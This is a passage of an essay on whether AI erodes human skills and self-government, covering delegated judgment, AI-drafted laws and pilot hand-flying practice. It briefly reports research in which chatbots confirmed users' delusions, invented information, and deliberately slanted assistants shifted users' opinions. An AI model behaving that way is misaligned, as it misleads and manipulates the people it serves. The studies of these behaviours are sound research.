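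Jurkovic and colleagues had to read a long argument, find its weak steps and decide whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Critics of AI fear that people will lose the ability to reason this way. But few people need to do it at that level, and being able to write a good essay doesn't enable anyone to inspect a neural network. Other citizens mainly need to judge which checkers to trust, for example by asking who pays them and what the company let them see. Machines can do part of the checking, but somebody then has to decide whether to trust those machines.

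### Deciding what to want

An AI that never failed or deceived anyone could tell a town what a new development in a nearby forest would cost, how many jobs it would bring and which species would lose their habitat. The residents would still have to decide how much they cared about the forest. They couldn't look this up, and many wouldn't have a settled view until they had argued about it.

In self-government, the case for keeping a skill applies to nearly everyone, because government is supposed to follow what the people want, and a small group of experts can't decide that for them. Russell also warns that because people's preferences change with experience, a machine built to satisfy them might gradually change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. The public's contentment would then be poor evidence that it was governed well.

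People have always taken many of their political aims from parties, churches and newspapers. Deferring to a chatbot may be no worse, and a chatbot that knows the user well might give better advice than a party leaflet. But parties compete openly, and voters know roughly what each one stands for. If a few AI systems advised hundreds of millions of people in private, their influence would be harder to recognize and challenge.

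In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) propose that people keep setting goals and making decisions about values, while AI finds patterns and explores alternatives. They think the danger is "unstructured delegation", not deskilling as such, and suggest requiring AI to justify its answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. This is sensible, but it assumes that people can keep setting good goals while they delegate most of the reasoning. McCloskey's objection about writing applies here too, since people often discover what they want while working out the details of how to get it.

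### How often people hand over their judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two work at Anthropic. The paper calls people disempowered when their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. It distinguishes this from losing a skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. Someone who cares about a forest, but is too busy to write about it and submits an AI-written comment that misstates their view, has been disempowered without losing any skill.

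Software sorted the conversations by their potential for such harm, and few reached the worst level. In 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, the chatbot did something like confirm a delusion or invent information. Users systematically handed over their moral judgment in even fewer conversations, though in more than 1 in 10,000.

Moderate cases were more common, and their frequency varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% about society and culture, compared with less than 1% about software. In some of the worst cases, users asked for one romantic message after another and apparently sent them word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

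Two findings suggest that the problem may not correct itself. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the rise may only reflect a change in who sent feedback. But if people like having decisions made for them, companies that train AI on users' approval will tend to make AI that does this more often.

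The study is better evidence about delegation than about lost skill. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's judgment had declined over time. They usually couldn't see what users did afterward either, and they detected no case in which a user had adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. Most of the troubling examples also concern private life, and someone who lets a chatbot write their love letters may still hold firm political views.

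### Shifted opinions and similar texts

Experiments provide more direct evidence that AI can influence what people think about public questions. In the study that Fourie cites, a slanted writing assistant shifted people's opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found a similar effect in an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Participants given an assistant that favored one side argued for that side more often, and their answers in a later survey leaned the same way.

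These assistants were slanted on purpose, and the surveys came soon after the writing. The results show that whoever controls a popular writing tool could use it to influence opinion, but not that ordinary chatbots do so to the same degree or that people had become worse at reasoning. People who had written unaided all their lives were affected within minutes, so writing practice evidently gives limited protection.

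AI can also make different people's writing more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) had people write argumentative essays with two models, a more basic one and one trained to follow instructions. Only the second model made the essays more similar in their wording and main points. The similarity came mainly from the text the model supplied, and what the writers added themselves stayed as varied as before. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more like that of Americans.

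Similar opinions can be a problem for a democracy even when each person's opinion improves. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(101, *k*) · 0.6^*k* · 0.4^(101−*k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101

where *k* is the number of people who are right and C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. This comes to about 98%. Now suppose that everyone follows the same AI, which is right 80% of the time. Each voter has become much more reliable, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time, because they all make the same mistakes.

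Real voters are never this independent, since they watch the same news and talk to one another. Many political questions also have no right answer, and an AI that was right 99% of the time would beat the crowd. But the example shows why testing individual voters could miss a loss to the whole electorate. It also suggests that people could limit this loss by consulting different AI systems, which has little to do with skill.

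### Laws and speeches drafted with AI

Public bodies have started to delegate some of their writing to AI. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimates from word patterns that AI had written or modified nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. Neither is much evidence about who did the thinking, because a press release usually reports decisions people have already made.

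A 2023 case in Porto Alegre, Brazil, went further. City councilman Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and only afterward did Rosário reveal that ChatGPT had written it. The draft also included provisions he hadn't requested, such as a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter. These were reasonable, and residents may have got a better law. But part of the policy came from ChatGPT, and the other council members couldn't take that into account when they voted.

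The case doesn't show that the council had lost any skill. Legislators have long passed bills that lobbyists or staff wrote, often without reading every clause. A councilman can still defend an AI-written rule in public, change it if residents object, and lose his seat over it. Self-government would be in more danger if nobody on the council could explain why the deadline was 30 days, or if nobody thought they needed to.

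Officials also use AI to read what the public sends them. The British government has tested a tool called Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. The government reported that in a 2025 trial on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult's results were close to those of human analysts. Such tools could let officials take account of far more responses than they have time to read. They could also mean that a chatbot writes a resident's comment, another AI summarizes it for the ministry, and no official reads the argument in the resident's own words. A list of common themes is most likely to omit an argument that only one person makes.

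### Citizens who could not take part before

The opposing argument is that most people never had the skills that critics want to protect, and that AI helps them make themselves heard. The Brookings commentary makes this argument about letters to city councils. Some evidence now supports it, much of it from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that forwards them to banks and other lenders.

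Liang and colleagues estimated that about 18% of the text in these complaints was AI-assisted by late 2024. Use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees, which is unusual for a new technology. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin, in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, examined more than a million complaints and found that those written with AI were more likely to win some relief. People who use AI may have better cases or be more persistent, so the comparison alone is weak evidence that AI helped. But rewriting a complaint with AI also made relief more likely in the researchers' experiments.

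AI can also increase people's own knowledge of the law. Hang Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling*, randomly assigned people with no legal training to read either a definition of a legal concept or the definition with an AI-written story illustrating it. Non-native English speakers who read the story understood the concept better and remembered more in a later test.

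AI may help groups as well as individuals. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had small groups in Britain write down their views on divisive questions. An AI drafted a statement that the group might agree on, then revised it after members criticized it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. Members still had to state their views and criticize the AI's draft, so they kept much of the practice that Tocqueville valued.

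When letters are easier to write, their recipients have a harder time judging how much the senders care. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters on policy issues to about 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, wrote the rest. Legislators answered the AI's letters almost as often as the students', with a gap of less than two percentage points. AI can therefore help a resident who struggles to write. But a well-written letter used to be a sign that somebody cared enough to spend an evening on it, and a single lobbyist can now send thousands. Councils may give letters less weight and rely more on meetings, where people have to speak for themselves.

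Residents who would otherwise have stayed silent lose little practice when AI writes their letters. Some may send one letter and never think about the council again, while others may get a reply, go to a meeting and learn there how to argue with their neighbors. To find out which is more common, researchers could offer randomly chosen residents AI help with a first letter and count how many later attend a meeting, vote or write again.

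## What keeps skills alive when machines do the work

People used to keep their skills by doing their work, without anyone planning it. Once a machine does the work, somebody has to arrange practice, pay for it and persuade people to do it. Airlines have been trying to do this for years, and schools, universities and AI companies have started more recently.

### Making pilots fly by hand

The simplest way to keep a skill is to make people use it. US rules require airlines to train pilots in certain manual skills, such as recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings, which the Air France copilots had never practiced at high altitude. On ordinary flights, hand-flying is voluntary. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to promote it, and the agency repeated the advice four years later (Werfelman, *Maintaining Manual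 Skills*, 2017).

The fullest version is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which isn't binding either. It encourages pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially whole flights, when conditions such as weather and traffic allow. It advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. Avoiding unsupported quotas is reasonable, but without a number it is hard to tell whether an airline has followed the advice on hand flying.

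It is also hard to tell whether the advice has worked. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, examined the FAA's record. According to AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills*, the auditors found that the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots were flying by hand more. PBS reported that only five of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, which now takes up most of pilots' time.

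Later surveys suggest that many pilots still get little practice. *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020) reports a survey of 5,650 pilots by IATA, the airlines' trade association. About 36% of those who answered the question said their airline supported hand-flying without limits. The figure was 57% in Europe and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. Few respondents worked in North America, so the survey provides little evidence about the FAA's influence. Some pilots said they left the autopilot on because managers used flight data to punish deviations. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) covers a survey of just over 20 airlines. Of these, 30% admitted knowing little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. One respondent said less experienced pilots practiced less than experienced ones.

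Practicing on passenger flights is cheap but may carry some risk. FlightGlobal reports an objection from Europe that airlines see more unstable approaches in their flight data when they allow it. Europe's regulator, EASA, is also more cautious than the FAA, and its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practice. Simulators remove the danger, but the FAA warns that pilots know many of the hand-flown exercises so well that passing them may not show their true skill. It suggests less familiar tests, such as flying a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or help from controllers.

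The comparison of short-haul and long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* is still the best evidence that practice works, but it didn't test any rule or advice. An office that wanted its staff to write some reports without AI would probably have the same problem as the airlines. If managers compare those reports with AI-polished ones and mark the writers down, staff will soon stop volunteering to write them.

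### Writing first and asking afterward

Following Fourie's advice to write one's own account before consulting a chatbot requires no regulator, but it takes self-control. *Who Thinks First?*, an October 2026 experiment run mostly by researchers at Google, tested software that provides some of that self-control.

The researchers had 398 adults write an essay of at least 200 words on the four-day workweek, using four summaries of research. One group wrote alone, and another had an ordinary chatbot that would write text on request. The other two groups started with a guiding chatbot that would discuss their essay but not write it. In one of these, called Engage-to-Unlock, people got access to the ordinary chatbot once they had stated a position and given at least one argument for it. In the other, each person got access after the same delay as someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless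 of what they had written.

Everyone then judged eight short AI-written passages about the same research, without AI. Half the passages contained an error of evidence or reasoning.

| | Wrote alone | Ordinary chatbot | Earned it | Waited for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Messages to the chatbot | n/a | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the chatbot | n/a | 47% | 27% | 25% |
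| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

People who earned access to the chatbot judged the passages about three minutes faster than people who waited for it, and they sent more messages. They were not significantly more accurate, and they copied about as much. Even the difference in speed is uncertain, because the researchers recruited the waiting group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Also, 34 of the waiting group's 94 members never got the ordinary chatbot before submitting their essays, 14 of them because a timer failed.

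The comparison with the ordinary chatbot is more reliable because the researchers assigned those groups at random. People who had to earn access copied much less. They spent about five more minutes writing and five fewer judging, so they took no longer overall. The researchers suggest that they judged faster because thinking first had given them a better grasp of the material. But people who wrote alone had done all their own thinking, and they took 21 minutes to judge, almost as long as those with the ordinary chatbot. The guiding chatbot may explain more of the difference. The Engage-to-Unlock group sent it about four-fifths of their messages, and fewer than half of those who unlocked the ordinary chatbot ever asked it anything.

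Nobody tested how well the participants could later write without AI, so the experiment shows a way to get people to do more of their own work, but not that doing it maintains or builds their skills. Writing first may also be poor advice for someone in a hurry. The researchers cite a 2026 study by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to AI helped people think critically when time was short, but could hurt when they had enough time.

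### Exams without AI

An exam can protect a skill by giving students a reason to learn it. Medina's *Protecting Student Cognition in the Age of AI* describes a 2026 case at Brown University. Students in economist Roberto Serrano's course averaged nearly 96% on a take-home midterm, far above the course's usual results. Serrano suspected that many had used AI, and replaced the take-home final with a supervised, in-person exam. The average fell to under 49%.

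The scores suggest that the midterm had stopped measuring what students could do by themselves. The 47-point drop doesn't measure lost skill, though, because students usually have more time and notes for a take-home exam, and a final may cover harder material. Medina, who teaches English in New York City, sees a similar gap between the polished essays students bring from home and what they write in class with a pencil.

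Handwritten exams have been coming back. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets American students use for them, had risen in a year by more than 30% at Texas A&M and by nearly 50% at the University of Florida. Sales figures don't show that anyone learned more. A handwritten exam also tests only what a student can compose in an hour or two, not whether they can revise an argument over several weeks, the kind of writing Kellogg and McCloskey value most.

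Students can write at length, with or without AI, and then have to explain what they wrote in an oral defense. This partly addresses Socrates's complaint that a text can't answer questions, because the examiner can question its author. The main drawback is the time it takes the examiner. Giving 200 students 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours, not counting the time to mark their essays.

Exams may reveal a loss of skill without preventing it. The Chinese students who started using AI knew that closed-book exams were coming, but their scores apparently fell anyway. Chess players also face regular tests without computers, but they chose to play chess and want to win. Students who don't much care about a subject may need supervised practice as well as supervised exams.

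### Chatbots that hold back answers

AI companies could build the practice into their products. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic introduced study or learning modes, in which the chatbot asks questions and gives hints rather than giving the answer. Unlike the proposal to blur AI's advice, this doesn't require making the AI less accurate.

The evidence for AI tutoring tools is mixed. The guarded tutor in the Turkish trial neither helped nor harmed students, and the students in Sierra Leone who gained from Google's tutoring feature used it in scheduled lessons. At home, students can leave study mode whenever they tire of it, and independent tests of what they do when they have that choice are hard to find.

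*Who Thinks First?* offers some hope. Its guiding chatbot used instructions for Guided Learning, the study mode in Google's Gemini. This chatbot was the default, and most messages still went to it after people could switch. A good default may therefore do much to keep people using a chatbot that guides them. However, the participants were paid adults in a single session, with no grade at stake. By contrast, the chess students who had an answer button pressed it more as the weeks went on.

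People also tend to dislike software that makes them think. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on bad AI advice when the software made them reason about the problem first, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People in the Engage-to-Unlock group reported more effort than those using the ordinary chatbot (5.2 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more frustration. A company that judges its product by users' ratings has little reason to add features that demand this effort.

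### Ten papers among 18,000

Researchers who work on AI safety could press companies to measure deskilling, but few of them study it. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten concerned cognitive or mental health. Two of those were about addiction to AI, and none was about deskilling. AI developers' technical reports also contained little on the subject.

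Chalkidis and Søgaard mainly blame incentives for the neglect of deskilling. The law requires companies to deal with hate speech and illegal content, and customers trust a chatbot more if it makes fewer factual errors. But companies are under no such pressure to protect their users' skills, and they may lose business if people use their products less. Deskilling is also harder to study. Software can spot an abusive sentence in one reply, but a loss of skill shows up only over many conversations, if at all. Academics often follow the industry's priorities and prefer problems they can publish on quickly. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this account rests heavily on their perception.

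The incentives can't be quite as one-sided as this implies, since companies did build study modes, and schools and parents are customers too. The count also makes the neglect look somewhat worse than it is, because a keyword search misses papers that describe the problem in other words, and researchers often publish this kind of work outside AI conferences. The Turkish math trial, for instance, appeared in a general science journal. But the people who design and train the models mostly read AI conference papers, so the gap there still matters.

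Chalkidis and Søgaard propose training chatbots to give "critical AI feedback", which means asking users to reflect and take part instead of immediately giving long answers. They also suggest time limits for people who rely on AI too much. They haven't tested either idea on users. In one of their examples, someone asks for a recipe and the chatbot responds with questions meant to make the person think about the request. Most people who ask for a recipe just want to make a meal, and it isn't obvious what skill the questions would preserve.

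### Which skills are worth the effort

Preserving a skill that people no longer use can be a waste of time. Students could spend the hours they give to long division learning statistics instead. Anyone who wants to preserve a skill should be able to explain why it is worth the time.

The answer depends on how rare and how grave the need for the skill is, how fast it fades, and how few people must have it. As a rough rule, practice is worth its cost when

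*p* × *L* × *b* > *n* × *c*

with these symbols:

- *p* is the chance in a given year that people will need the skill without the machine.
- *L* is the loss if they can't cope.
- *b* is how much practice raises their chance of coping.
- *n* is the number of people who must practice.
- *c* is the yearly cost of practice for each of them.

Suppose a hospital group has a 5% chance each year of a long computer failure, which would cost it $20 million if the staff couldn't work on paper. If a yearly drill raises their chance of being able to work on paper by 50 percentage points, the drill is worth $500,000 a year. At $100 per person, drilling 2,000 staff costs $200,000, well below that benefit, while drilling all 10,000 costs $1 million, twice the benefit. If the skill fades so fast that the 2,000 need four drills a year, the cost rises to $800,000 and the group should train fewer people.

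A skill that is rarely needed is less valuable, but people also won't keep it through their ordinary work. Deliberate practice therefore makes most sense for skills that are rarely needed but very important when they are. People practice commonly needed skills anyway, and they can let a skill go if the need for it is rare and trivial, or if they would have time to relearn it, as the accountants did.

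How fast a skill fades is often the hardest part to estimate, because its components fade at different rates. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, put 24 airline pilots in simulators. Eight were flying regularly, eight had been away for 6 to 12 months, and eight for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the automated systems worked seemed to fade more than other knowledge, and gathering and combining information seemed to suffer more than planning or communicating. With only eight pilots in each group, these findings are tentative, and time away didn't explain all the differences. But they suggest that refresher training should cover the automated systems as well as flying without them.

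The table applies the test to five skills. The entries are judgments, and several of the rates are unknown.

| Skill | Need for it without AI or automation | Harm if people lack it | How fast it fades | Who must have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying with false airspeed readings | Very rare | Hundreds of deaths | Probably within months | Every airline pilot |
| Running a clinic on paper | Rare | Delayed or wrong treatment | Unknown | Some staff on each shift |
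| Drafting an emergency law | Rare | Serious in a long outage | Unknown | A few officials |
| Writing a routine email | Rare | Slight | Unknown | Hardly anyone |
| Judging a political argument | Frequent | Serious if many people lack it | Unknown | Most citizens |

Of these skills, judging political arguments matters most for self-government. Citizens have chances to practice it every week, unlike skills that need emergency drills, so the danger is that they stop using those chances. Maintaining the skill across a large population also takes fewer resources than the number of people would suggest, because they can practice while doing something useful, such as arguing about a budget at a town meeting.

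The test works best for skills people already have. It is a poorer guide to what children should learn, because nobody knows which children will become the few officials who can draft a law, and many more have to start learning than will finish. People also learn some skills by first learning others. A student who will never need to write an essay at work may still need to write them at school, if writing essays turns out to be how people learn to judge them.
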